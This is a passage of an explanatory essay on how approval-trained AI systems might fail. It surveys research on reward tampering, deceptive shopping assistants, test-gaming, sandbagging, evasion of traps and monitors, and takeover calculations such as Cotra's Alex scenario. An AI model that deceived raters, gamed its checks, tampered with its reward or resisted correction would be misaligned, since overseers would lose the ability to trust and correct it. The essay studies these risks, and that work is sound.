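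A reader asked Gillen why a system with such problems couldn't warn its developers. Gillen agreed that it might if the change was gradual, such as slowly coming to know more than its overseer. He expected many changes to be too fast for that, because a system can drop a habit as soon as it examines it and finds no reason to keep it. Gillen thinks developers who rely on repeated testing and fixing are almost certain to fail. He based this estimate on imagining designs and counting the faults that tests would miss, which he admits is hard to do without bias. Still, his comparison shows a real limit, because Arthur and Hugh can only repair problems that at least one of them can detect, however willing Arthur is to help.

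What corrigibility requires is also sometimes unclear. *The limits of corrigibility* argues that outside a few simple examples, a strongly corrigible system has to work out what people value, and that this matters more as its decisions become more powerful and long-term. Obeying an off button is simple, but it is harder to tell whether a briefing has informed Hugh or manipulated him, since any briefing leaves things out and Arthur has to decide which omissions Hugh would care about.

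In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi instead builds corrigibility in explicitly. The agent has separate objectives for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and having little impact, all ranked above its task. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in the off-switch game, a simplified model in which a system chooses whether to let a person turn it off. Christiano's argument lacks such proofs, but Nayebi's proofs depend on explicit objectives that Christiano hoped to do without.

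### A distorted goal compared with indifference

The broader hope doesn't require a system built exactly like Arthur. For example, the city might choose between two AI systems to run its security service. One minimizes the service's electricity bill, so residents matter to it only when they use electricity or get in its way. The other seeks high ratings from residents. It may flatter them and hide bad news, but their reactions are relevant to nearly everything it does, and most of them would react badly to being hurt, deceived or shut out. Even a distorted goal about people therefore gives the second system reasons for restraint that the first lacks.

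The claims that people stay alive, stay informed and stay able to correct the system need separate arguments, because people can be safe in one respect and not in another. Inmates of a well-run prison, for example, stay alive and know where they are, but they can't leave.

### Alive

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano wrote that developers could probably keep AI systems from killing people by having the systems act in ways that lead to videos people would rate as acceptable. People would rate footage of a massacre as terrible even if they didn't understand AI. He thought much discussion of AI safety focused on giving AI systems an objective that stops them from killing everyone, which he considered neither the important nor the interesting part of the problem. In the failures he had in mind, the videos still look fine when things have gone badly wrong, because the problems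 involve facts too complicated for people to follow.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied by quoting Christiano's own description of a system of this kind. Christiano had written that a camera can show a good world either because the world is good or because someone has tampered with the camera, and that tampering may be much easier. The system might help an outside hacker corrupt the sensor, or copy itself to another server to arrange the attack. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build anything with this weakness.

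Christiano answered that he was describing the most likely failures, and that he expected people to avoid catastrophe in most cases by solving the problem well enough. Where they failed, he expected them to at least prevent the crudest outcomes, such as an AI that corrupts the sensors and kills people. Most plausible ways of corrupting a camera involve intermediate stages that contain hints of the tampering. A weaker AI could recognise those hints, and the system would get a low rating. He thought this defence would break down eventually, but quite late.

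So the claim holds only where developers make an effort and trustworthy AI systems check the plans. Under those conditions it is persuasive, because killing large numbers of people takes many steps, and an ordinary person who saw those steps would object to nearly all of them. Whether people rate the plan or the outcome matters little, as long as they see it accurately.

A much weaker argument for survival is that an approval-seeking system needs living people to give approval. It doesn't need everyone, and its average rating rises if the most dissatisfied people die. A system that pursues the stored rating may not need anyone. The better reason to expect survival is that people would object to the killing and their objections would count.

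### Informed

People dislike being deceived, but they can only mark a system down for a lie if they discover it. Christiano tries to deal with this by having the system predict what Hugh would say after long thought. Whether this rewards honesty depends on what Hugh can learn while thinking.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping assistants. In each conversation, a customer wanted a product, such as a television, with a particular feature, and the assistant could see details of three options that the customer couldn't. The researchers scored the customer's result as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. A large language model played the customers and supplied the ratings used in training.

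When customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their actual results fell until they averaged below zero. In one example, the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K screen that two of the televisions had one, when neither did. Thinking longer wouldn't have helped this customer much, because nearly everything they knew about the televisions came from the assistant.

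Liang and colleagues explain the result by comparing two ways of estimating how satisfied the customer will be. Let *U* be the customer's eventual benefit and *s* the true state of the world, including what the television can do. An immediate rating reflects

E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from what the customer believes after the conversation

and the assistant can raise this number by changing the beliefs. The researchers instead had a separate model simulate what happened after the purchase and collected the rating once the customer had seen the outcome. That rating reflects

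E[U(s)], with *s* drawn from the simulation

which the assistant can't improve by making false claims to the customer. Assistants trained this way admitted when no option had the feature, and both satisfaction and results improved. The method also did better than immediate ratings in a study with human participants.

Honesty therefore improved when people rated results, even though Christiano's case for graceful failure depends on rating actions. Christiano does allow the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight, which a simulated purchase can provide. But Farquhar and colleagues warn against this use of hindsight, because the model in their loan experiment learned to pass on forbidden information when approval was based on a simulated decision and its result. The two findings are compatible because the scores covered different things. The shopping assistant had to be useful to score well,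 since its score covered what the customer wanted. The loan score rewarded correct decisions, which nationality predicted perfectly by design, so the model had a reason to break the rule against using nationality. Hindsight therefore exposes lies about anything the score covers but can also reward misconduct that the score leaves out.

Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval in advance and use other methods to counter flattery and misleading answers, such as AI systems that help people check claims. Their method can't remove flattery, because telling users what they want to hear takes only one step.

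Even a completely honest AI system may lead people astray if developers have selected it for producing plans that people like. Among thousands of honest plans, some will appeal to a reviewer because they flatter his politics, or because their best features are easy to describe and their worst ones are hard to imagine. Selection favors these plans, so a reviewer who hears only true statements may still approve one he will regret, even if nobody has manipulated him.

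People could ask the honest system which of its plans they would regret, and how to phrase questions so that the answers are good for them. This would catch many mistakes, but the system would have to know which omissions people care about, because no statement can correct every false impression. A system that can reliably avoid misleading people in the ways that matter to them already understands much of what they value. Honesty in the narrow sense still helps a great deal, since people can get true answers to any follow-up questions they think to ask.

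### Able to correct

A system that pursues approval of its present action has little reason to prevent correction later. Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem. In their terms, an agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could score higher by controlling it directly. An ordinary agent has control incentives over the present state and reward and all later ones. An agent that optimizes only its immediate reward and the overseer's advance approval has them over only the present state, that reward and that approval. It may therefore gain by fooling the overseer today, but not by disabling the off switch to collect more approval next week.

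The researchers also tested the theorem in practice by training a language model to write tests for a programming task and then write a program that was scored on those tests. An AI judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, so its programs scored well but failed the researchers' better tests. When each step earned only its own reward, the model gained nothing by making the second step easier, so it got lower scores on its own tests but wrote programs that worked better.

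Redwood Research offers a different reason to expect people to stay in charge, one that doesn't require approval of actions. It concerns *fitness-seekers*, systems that pursue whatever does well in training and evaluation, such as high reward on the current task. Many of them want things that people can grant with almost no sacrifice. A system that wants a 10 for this month's work doesn't need to run the city to get it, because the council can give it one. The system would gain little from a dangerous attempt to seize power, and the council could offer the score in exchange for good conduct.

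Fitness-seekers also tend to be selfish. If one copy of a system cares only about the reward for its own task, it will report another copy's misconduct if it is rewarded for doing so, so developers can use some copies to watch others. And because it can't wait years for its reward, it has to cheat now, often where developers can see it. Developers might also run "honest tests", which reward a system for revealing evidence that its own goals are dangerous.

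Redwood Research doesn't think these properties make fitness-seekers permanently safe. If developers withdraw every system that confesses in an honest test, they may select systems that have the same faults but don't confess. Some fitness-seekers want to stay in use, so they have a reason to hide anything that might get them replaced. If developers continuously train a system on how the whole project turns out, it might also come to treat the project as one long task, and its copies would then have less reason to betray one another.

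A system with goals that are easy to satisfy can also be easy to bribe. An outsider, or another AI system with more ambitious goals, can promise it the same high scores that the developers offer. One unusual copy of the system might also acquire a long-term goal while working on a difficult assignment and spread it to other copies through shared notes or code.

Redwood Research considers the most important early danger to be that people keep their authority but can't use it well. Fitness-seeking AIs work hard only on what someone might check. If developers ask them to study whether AI is safe, they may produce impressive reports with little substance. Capabilities research suffers less, because experiments and benchmarks quickly show whether something works. The developers could still stop the project at any time, but the reports would give them no reason to.

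The argument that the system's goals are easy to satisfy also has a gap when the goal is people's sincere approval. The council can record a 10 whenever it likes, but it can't make residents feel safe on request. A friendly official therefore can't fully satisfy a system that seeks sincere high ratings from residents, and critics, rival services and independent statistics may remain as much of an obstacle as ever.

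### Approving every step of the way

A series of actions can end badly even if people approved of each one. Nobody has ruled out a chain of individually attractive steps that leads from the present to a disaster. In a 2018 online exchange, one writer illustrated the problem by comparing a corrigible superintelligence to a messiah. People trust him because he listens to criticism, explains his plans and sincerely tries to help, and they might follow him anywhere.

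In the writer's story, an AI system that does only what its operators approve of rescues the world from collapse and ends disease and hunger. People begin to move their minds into computers, and those who hesitate join once they see how well their friends live there. Eventually almost everyone chooses to spend eternity in blissful contemplation. The last moral philosopher on Earth asks the system to help suffering wild animals. It replies that the others might once have cared about the animals but would now strongly disapprove of any interruption. It later runs vast numbers of simulations of tortured beings to work out how best to keep everyone blissful.

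Another participant objected that corrigibility would help a lot against ordinary disasters. If a corrigible messiah poisoned a few followers, the others could tell him to stop, and he would. The writer agreed and revised the essay to say that such a system would probably avoid killing everyone and would greatly improve human life, but might still waste most of the future's potential. How much that loss should count is a separate question about the value of a future that people don't control.

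Christiano disputed the writer's claim that the system would try to turn people into yes-men. He argued that an approval-directed agent doesn't take later approval into account when choosing an action. The writer withdrew the claim but still expected the system to change people in ways they wouldn't now endorse, because many different plans could win approval at each step and lead to very different outcomes. Christiano thought an instruction to take the highest-rated action left no such freedom. He also asked why people with better knowledge and far more time to think would choose worse than people today, and whether the same thing couldn't happen without AI.

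That last point is fair, since people could always make a series of appealing choices and end up somewhere they would have hated. AI could make this worse by offering attractive steps faster than people can think about where they lead. A system like Arthur would slow down if Hugh wanted it to, so the outcome depends heavily on whether Hugh stops to ask where he is going. In the story, nobody stops to ask until nearly everyone has lost the desire to.

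### Which claims hold up best

The arguments apply differently to the three things a system might pursue.

| | Approval of actions | Approval of results | Stored rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alive** | Likely, since people would reject a plan to kill them if they understood it | Likely until the system can fake what people see | Little protection once the system controls the record |
| **Informed** | Only as far as people can check claims in advance | Better when lies come to light, worse when the system can hide them for good | Little reason for honesty unless it earns a score |
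| **Able to correct** | Fairly likely, since later ratings don't count | Doubtful, since a correction could lower later ratings | Likely at first, while a granted score is the easiest way to get one |

The claim that people stay alive is the strongest of the three, because people recognise killing without expert help and object to it whether they are judging plans or results. The claim that they stay informed is the weakest, because Liang and colleagues produced the opposite with ordinary ratings and a simple shop. Its weakness also undermines the claim that people can correct the system, since people who believe all is well won't use the powers they still have.

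People's ability to correct the system depends most on rating its actions rather than their results. If later ratings also count, the system has a reason to protect those ratings by resisting anyone who might change its goal. Rating actions does much less to keep people informed, and the shopping experiment suggests that rating results can sometimes do more.

The two most reassuring arguments apply to different kinds of system. One is that people's objections to killing would protect them, which holds if the system's goal depends on what people think. The other is that the system would be easy to satisfy, which is most true if its goal is only a number. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to explain how one system could have both properties, or why each kind would be safe enough without the other's protection.

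Developers might also be unable to build Arthur on purpose. In the 2014 essay on Arbital, Christiano worried about searching through possible agents and keeping whichever behaved best, without understanding how it worked. Such a search might produce an agent that pursues the measure of approval used in the search, or one that earns approval in tests and does something else afterwards, much as evolution produced humans who don't simply maximize their number of descendants. He thought at the time that developers were unlikely to build AI this way. Large neural networks are now trained in quite a similar way, but Christiano later changed his mind and wrote that this training could probably produce approval-directed agents after all. Farquhar and colleagues claim less for their own method. It stops training from rewarding plans whose benefits come only later, but a model may still make such plans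 because of something else it has learned.

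## The case for abrupt catastrophe: taking over the source of approval

The hope that a goal about people would protect them is older than Christiano's Arthur. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines whose basic emotion is love for all humans. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would exploit their loopholes. He wanted developers to train simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build that skill permanently into more intelligent machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy. Hibbard saw that a machine that maximized average happiness might gain from the deaths of unhappy people, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of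 her children.

### Smiles and smiley faces

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) calls that a contradiction, because the machine would have to be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

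They argued about it by email that June, under the subject line "Two draft papers". In his longest reply, Yudkowsky granted that any superintelligence could tell a human smile from a smiley. He doubted that it would classify them as Hibbard wanted, with only the human smile counted as happiness. He illustrated this with an old, possibly untrue story that he tells more fully in *Magical Categories* (2008). Army researchers train a neural network on 50 photos of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It sorts another 100 photos perfectly, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tests it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise clouds, and even a planet-sized network would have made the same mistake with the same photos.

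Training on labelled examples leaves room for an enormous number of mistakes. There are 2^65,536 black-and-white pictures measuring 256 pixels on each side, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups. A thousand labelled examples still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000) ways that fit every label, and nobody can tell from the examples which one the system has learned. The examples also can't include molecular smileys that the machine is not yet able to make. Yudkowsky argued in an earlier email that by the time it can make them, their vast number will completely outweigh its programmers' frowns.

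In his last email, Hibbard replied that people agree about nearly all classifications, since otherwise they couldn't understand one another. He argued that a good enough learner would match that consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. By then he had given up on building in a fixed ability to recognise happiness. He now preferred a machine that would keep learning what humans and happiness are, guided by agreement from the people it currently recognised. In another email he also patched the goal, for instance by counting dead people as maximally unhappy so that the machine would never gain by killing unhappy people. Yudkowsky compared such patches to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He thought the new design would fill space with tiny objects that say "Yes, that's happiness!"

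Hibbard's view that a machine can learn the human concept of happiness looks better than it did in 2006. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that they therefore need to understand ideas such as honesty and helpfulness very early. But a system can understand what people mean by happiness and still pursue something else. Hibbard's reward for agreement is also a signal that a powerful machine could produce for itself.

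*Magical Categories* also makes an argument that doesn't depend on classification. Suppose the machine can identify exactly which facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it wires real faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies of them. A commenter on the essay added that the programmers' few smiles add almost nothing to the total for a machine that counts smiles. Its main reason to behave well early on would be to avoid making the programmers suspicious.

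Hibbard eventually conceded most of this. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong, but said his own error made it moot.

### When control pays

The argument that survived this dispute applies to approval as well as to smiles. In the city with the AI security service, it goes like this:

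1. Good policing doesn't guarantee high ratings, because a run of burglaries can spoil any month. Controlling the residents, the survey or the database would make high ratings more certain.
2. If city staff discovered this, they would lower the ratings or replace the system.
3. The system therefore also gains by making sure that nobody can interfere.
4. A failed attempt would cost it its ratings, so it waits until it is strong enough to succeed.

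A little algebra shows when the system would try. Suppose ordinary work brings it an amount *a* of what it wants each month, and full control would bring it *b*. A takeover needs *c* months, during which it gets nothing, and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, it gets nothing ever again. A system that cares about the next *T* months gains by trying when

p(T − c)b > Ta

Let *a* be 0.9, *b* be 1 and *c* be six months. A system that optimizes over the next ten years needs a 95% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, and one that optimizes over six months or less should never try. Suppose instead that the system maximizes its number of high ratings and could manufacture raters, so that control would bring a thousand times as much as ordinary work. Over ten years, a chance of about 0.1% is then enough.

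The argument therefore requires a system that plans far ahead and has a goal that honest work falls far short of satisfying. That goal must also concern results or records, because residents, if asked in advance, would rate seizing the survey computers very badly. Arthur doesn't fit this description, since later ratings don't affect his choices.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne gave a more formal version in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. Given the agent's experience so far, its reward could be either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can test this by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, the reward is the number the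 camera sees, and the agent can then plan to keep a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible.

Cohen and his co-authors also explain why such an agent might not stop once it reaches the maximum score of 1. Something could always break the camera or remove the card, and the agent can keep reducing that risk by spending more energy on defences, energy that people also need for growing food and other purposes.

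This conclusion depends on several assumptions. The agent must be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about the world, plan rationally, and see the value of experiments. It must not have a strong built-in preference for the explanation that people intended, and testing the explanations must take few resources. Taking control must also be possible, and the agent must be able to overcome people who try to stop it.

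The assumption about built-in preferences is the most doubtful for current models, since training on human writing might favour the explanation people intended, much as Hibbard hoped. Testing may also be risky for the agent if city staff check the database every day and would notice a single false entry. The argument also concerns an agent that receives rewards as it acts and keeps learning what produces them, while a language model in everyday use usually receives none. Still, the agent in the example would take over without any malice towards people, because it has correctly worked out where its reward comes from.

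### From small deceptions to takeover

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) describes how ordinary training might lead to a takeover. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on many kinds of task, using human ratings and automatic scores. Alex sometimes gets a better rating by hiding flaws in its work. Magma catches and penalizes some of these deceptions. As in Christiano's 2021 story, the penalties might teach honesty or only better concealment. If they teach concealment, each round of penalties leaves Alex more patient and harder to catch, until Magma finds nothing wrong and gives it more important work. Alex takes over when it is confident that it can keep control permanently.

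Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay suggest several ways Alex could tamper with the rating process. It could edit the record of its predictions after seeing what happened. It could send raters a message that looks like a routine attention check and tells them to click thumbs up, or change the software to store each thumbs down as a thumbs up. It could also offer a Magma employee ideas good enough to earn a promotion in exchange for altering its scores. Cotra considers such tricks more speculative than flattery and other softer manipulation. People would find them much more alarming, and Alex would know that getting caught could lead to a heavy penalty or a large retraining project. But if a trick works even once without being discovered, training strengthens whatever led Alex to try it.

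Cotra then argues that simple remedies change which behaviour is rewarded without changing Alex's reason for seeking reward. For example, Magma could have Alex talk to people who think the Earth is flat while people who know better rate its honesty. Sixth-graders could likewise rate how Alex treats third-graders, ninth-graders could rate how it treats sixth-graders, and so on. But Magma eventually runs out of better-informed raters. Alex can then behave as though the best ones available are always watching and exploit whatever they get wrong. Even if the medieval Catholic Church had trained Alex with the finest scholars of the age, complete honesty would not have received the best ratings.

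Magma could also set traps, such as giving Alex an apparent chance to hack the rating website and then penalizing it heavily for trying. Cotra grants that this would make Alex less likely to take real opportunities, including some it would have got away with, because it couldn't always tell them from traps. Traps would deter Alex less once it could recognize them or was strong enough to disregard the penalty.

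*Truth and Advantage*, from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, argues that training in honesty might not last because deceiving people would often help a system reach its goals, and training can't change that fact. The essay compares training a system not to exploit this fact with training one not to notice that the Earth is round. A less capable system will believe flat-earth rants, but a more capable one may work out the planet's circumference from shadows in two Egyptian cities using trigonometry, which developers can't remove without crippling the system. Similarly, a system that has learned to avoid familiar deceptions may encounter a new kind that doesn't trigger the habit. The argument rests mostly on this comparison, for which the essay admits it offers little defence.

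Carlsmith disagrees about how much this matters. People often choose not to lie even when they see that lying would benefit them, and he thinks AI safety will depend largely on systems that refuse dangerous actions in a similar way. The systems' motives needn't be exactly right. Image classifiers work well enough for real use despite making mistakes that no person would make, and a system's refusals could be just as odd but still cover the situations it actually meets. He accepts that a system with long-term aims might look for the nearest harmful plan that its refusals don't rule out, so he would try to avoid giving it such aims except where following instructions requires them. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange minds more intelligent than people to turn down power.

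Cotra's argument is hard to test. She wrote in 2022 that simple experiments on the models of the time would hardly change her mind, and compared them to aliens experimenting on mice to learn whether to fear a human spaceship. She said she would be impressed if researchers could repeatedly predict how a model would fail to use an ability it has, even when training rewards using it. For example, they might show that a model knows what red is, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones. Skeptics would find this standard hard to meet. Her argument also shows only that penalties could teach concealment, not how often they would teach honesty instead.

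Part II of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes another way an abrupt catastrophe could happen. Training tries a huge range of behaviours, and some may come from systems that seek influence. Such a system works hard for good ratings because people give more influence to systems that perform well. Christiano doesn't know how common these systems would be, but he expects them to be difficult to remove, since each test favours the ones that are best at looking harmless. Once they run much of the economy, people may be unable to recover if many fail together. He imagines this happening during a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems stop cooperating, which gives others less reason to continue, and the failures spread.

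These systems pursue approval only as a means to another goal. Their ratings look the same as those of systems that pursue approval for its own sake, but developers can't secure their cooperation by giving them higher scores.

### Giving the system what it wants

Developers could try to stop the ratchet by satisfying the system before it has a reason to cheat. In 2026 Redwood Research proposed that developers give AI systems nearly everything that takes few resources to provide, as long as the systems aren't caught undermining human control. In the algebra above, this raises *a* until it almost equals *b*.

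Redwood Research applies the idea to Cotra's story. Magma first finds out what Alex wants by asking it and by offering it choices between certain and risky rewards. Suppose Alex won't give up a guaranteed reward of 1 for anything with more than a 1% chance of leaving it with 0. Magma then gives Alex a reward of 1 after every task in which it hasn't caught Alex subverting control, plus a small bonus for good work. Magma calculates the training update for this reward but doesn't apply it to the model in use, so rewarding Alex this way can't make the model worse.

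Alex now gains from a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds roughly

0.99 × its confidence that Magma will keep paying

Alex needs a 99% chance of a successful takeover if it completely trusts Magma to keep its promise, but just over 59% if it is only 60% confident. Magma's reputation for keeping promises matters as much as the size of the reward. Developers can make that reputation hard to establish by routinely putting AI systems in invented situations, which gives a system good reason to doubt that any offer is real.

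Satisfied systems might also do better work where nobody can check it, as is often the case in safety research. A hungry dog obeys a trainer who holds the food, but it may go looking for scraps once it is out of sight. A system that already has its reward might put its effort into the research instead of into impressing the reader. It might also give less effort, if reward was what kept it working after its program had failed the tests ten times.

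The proposal has made little progress in practice. A researcher tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having preferences of its own. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to a charity, with $5 more if it completed the task, and in the other it refused to choose. The model may have no such preferences, or it may think developers would disapprove of them.

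A mixture of goals is more dangerous than a wish for high scores alone. If 90% of a system's unwanted motivation is a wish for high scores and 10% is a wish for power, then once the wish for scores is satisfied, the wish for power determines what the system does next. The system would still be more cautious than one that wants only power, because it could lose its scores. A system might also attempt a takeover because it overestimates its chances. Redwood Research doesn't expect the bargain to hold once AI systems are vastly more powerful than people.

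Since the city can't hand over residents' sincere approval, a system that wants it would still have a reason to change the residents.

### People who are easier to please

People are hard to satisfy because they disagree with each other, get bored, and expect more once they have what they asked for. A system with enough control could make approval far more reliable by altering people, and it might get more approval for the same energy by replacing them with something simpler.

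In a comment on Clarke's *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), Donald Hobson argues that unless a goal specifically favours keeping things as they are, the world that scores best on it will look nothing like the present one. An AI police service meant to reduce crime might start with education programmes and cleaner air, since lead pollution affects behaviour. Hobson sees no sharp line between these measures and using nanotechnology to rewire people's brains until they are perfectly law-abiding puppets. Similarly, an AI with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by killing everyone. Hobson allows that people might live through decades of the slow failure Christiano describes before anything like this happens.

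Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument to systems that do care about people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), compares such a system to a conservationist. People who love nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change some things about them.

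Yudkowsky and Soares also list ways of caring about "free people getting what they want" that would go badly. The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict any of these outcomes, because they expect that an AI would never get as far as caring about people in any of these ways. They think humanity could one day build a system that does what people mean without first listing everything people value, but they don't expect current training methods to achieve it.

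These arguments weaken the claim that an approval-seeking system needs people. It needs whatever its goal counts as an approving person. Its training never includes a resident whose brain it has rewired or an artificial resident built to fill in surveys, so the training data fit equally well with two goals: approval from the city's present residents, and approval from anything that completes the form. Yudkowsky used molecular smileys to point out the same gap in Hibbard's proposal.

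The gap doesn't mean that a system will choose the worst interpretation. Most people would say that approval produced by rewiring someone's brain doesn't count as approval, and a model trained on human writing has probably learned this distinction. If residents also rate the system's plans in advance, they will give a plan to rewire them a very low score. The danger is greatest when a system judges plans by future ratings and can already carry them out without permission.

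Carlsmith agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if a system has long-term goals that aren't exactly right and pursues them hard enough, the resulting world will be roughly worthless to people. But he objects to treating every useful AI as such a system. He argues that developers can aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that small errors in what it cares about then matter much less.

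### Near misses

Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that an almost-right goal could also produce suffering that an indifferent system would have no reason to cause. He calls such outcomes *near misses*. An AI that only maximizes paperclips has no particular reason to create minds, but one with nearly human values might create enormous numbers of them, and a small mistake could make their lives terrible.

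His simplest example is a system with a perfect description of human values except for one wrong sign, so that it minimizes what it should maximize. The more precisely its developers described those values, the worse the outcome would be. In a less extreme example, people ask an AI to fill space with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. They suffer much less than victims of the first system would, since the AI isn't trying to hurt them, but there are a great many of them. An approval-optimizing system could make a similar mistake if it created minds that always gave high ratings regardless of how they felt.

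Tomasik uses a rough calculation to show why even a tiny risk might matter. If the future will contain a millionth of all possible suffering, teaching an AI to care about suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while a wrong sign could cause all possible suffering. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, the attempt does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a wrong sign is greater than one in a million. Alignment research might also raise the risk of near misses before lowering it, because it would first bring AI systems close enough to human values for a near miss and, if perfected, would prevent misses altogether.

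Small mistakes sometimes reverse a message. In 2016 an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign meant to call a fraudulent email "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate". This did more harm than a reply of gibberish would have, because hackers got into the campaign chairman's account.

Tomasik also gives reasons to doubt that near misses are the main danger. Developers can guard against them by using error-correcting memory, testing the system for obvious reversals, and having several teams write out its goal independently. An AI with nearly human values might still avoid creating the worst kinds of agony, whereas one that maximizes paperclips might simulate suffering animals if the results were useful. A distorted idea of consciousness could also lead an AI to create fewer conscious beings than a well-aligned one would. He has no firm view on whether near misses would cause more suffering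 overall than other failures.

Approval training gives developers some further protection against a sign error, because a model that sought disapproval would immediately start giving terrible answers. Developers would get much less warning of a system that created contented-looking minds, because its ratings would be excellent.

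## What training on approval makes a system want

The graceful-failure and slow-failure views both assume that a system trained on people's ratings ends up caring what people think. If it instead cares about a number in a database, or about something its developers never intended, people's objections matter to it only as long as people can punish it.

### Following instructions or earning ratings

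About two years after Christiano published *What failure looks like*, Richard Ngo, a co-author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, questioned whether AI systems would really pursue easily measured goals. He began with the skill Christiano's examples require. A police system that hides its failures has to anticipate which surveys might expose them and get past the people who object. An extortion scheme pays off only if nobody gets arrested months later, and developers would struggle to train a system on such a delayed outcome. A system that could do these things would have to reason roughly as broadly as a person does.

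But people can learn new jobs from a few examples and follow vague instructions, such as "make this neighbourhood safer". Ngo concluded that a system general enough to be dangerous should also be general enough to learn goals that are hard to measure. Christiano might answer that the system picks up a wrong goal early and then deceives everyone. Ngo thought the danger in that case was the familiar one of a scheming AI and had little to do with bad measures.

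Christiano replied that in his essay people are the ones who work by trial and error, while the system may fully understand what it is doing. Because people don't understand the system, they keep whichever systems score well and can't select for goals they can't score. A system could therefore know exactly what a safer neighbourhood is and still not pursue it. Ngo later added a note to his essay saying he had misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed the criticism.

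Ngo and Christiano disagreed about which goal a large language model would learn if developers gave it instructions in ordinary language and rewarded it when the person giving them thought it had succeeded. Ngo expected the model to learn to follow instructions. Christiano expected it to learn to do whatever that person would rate highly, which he considered a very natural version of following instructions.

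Ngo pointed out that the model reads the instruction and can ask questions about it, but usually doesn't see the reward. For much of its training it may not even have a concept of reward, as humans evolved without a concept of genetic fitness. It is also bad at fooling people early on, so doing what they ask and appearing to do it are nearly the same. By the time it can appear to do what they ask without doing it, its motives may already have formed.

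Christiano answered that a model that aims to please the rater scores higher in training than one that does what the rater asked, whenever the two conflict. He also thought models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled their data. Ngo granted that rewards for successful deception weakened his case, but he expected such rewards to be rare for most of training.

Much therefore depends on when a model's motives form and whether later training can change them. Current models are trained on text about AI training before anyone rewards them for anything, which weakens Ngo's point that they lack a concept of reward. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, which suggests that motives keep shifting during training.

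### From a week to a year

Developers can train a model on an hour's work many thousands of times, but not on ten years of running a city's police. Its behavior over those ten years depends on how it extends a goal it learned on shorter tasks.

Ngo argued that reducing reported crime over ten minutes has almost nothing in common with reducing it over ten years, so a goal that specific wouldn't carry over from short tasks to long ones. He thought a general habit of following instructions would carry over, and that it has no particular bias towards things that are easy to measure. Christiano saw no reason why a general habit of seeking high ratings wouldn't carry over just as well. He expected developers to find ways to make systems plan further ahead, but he thought those systems wouldn't necessarily make plans that people would endorse on reflection. He also didn't think the jump to longer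 tasks was very large, since going from one second to one month multiplies the length of a task by more than a million, while going from one month to two years multiplies it by only 24.

Ngo then distinguished the feedback developers use in training from the checks they use to decide whether to deploy a system or withdraw it. Training needs so many examples that developers can't spend much on each one. Another participant suggested that they could spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much on a deployment check, and Ngo imagined whole academic disciplines studying what the most powerful systems do. A system that had never trained on these checks wouldn't have learned to game them. The more the checks differed from its training, the fewer bad motives would lead it to do well on both.

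Christiano expected a smaller difference, because developers could collect, for instance, 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans and would keep adjusting the training until their systems passed the later checks. Both kinds of feedback also measure how things look to people. If training uses ratings given after a week and the later check uses ratings given after a year, a system can pass both by making things look good for a year. Developers then can't compare training methods by their results, because a method that teaches the wrong goal also produces high ratings after a year.

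This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find the right method by experiment, but it doesn't show that the wrong goal is likely. Christiano was willing to argue that people who really tried had at least a 25% or 50% chance of getting a system with good motives, and at most a 50% or 75% chance. By the end, he and Ngo agreed that the central question was how systems generalize.

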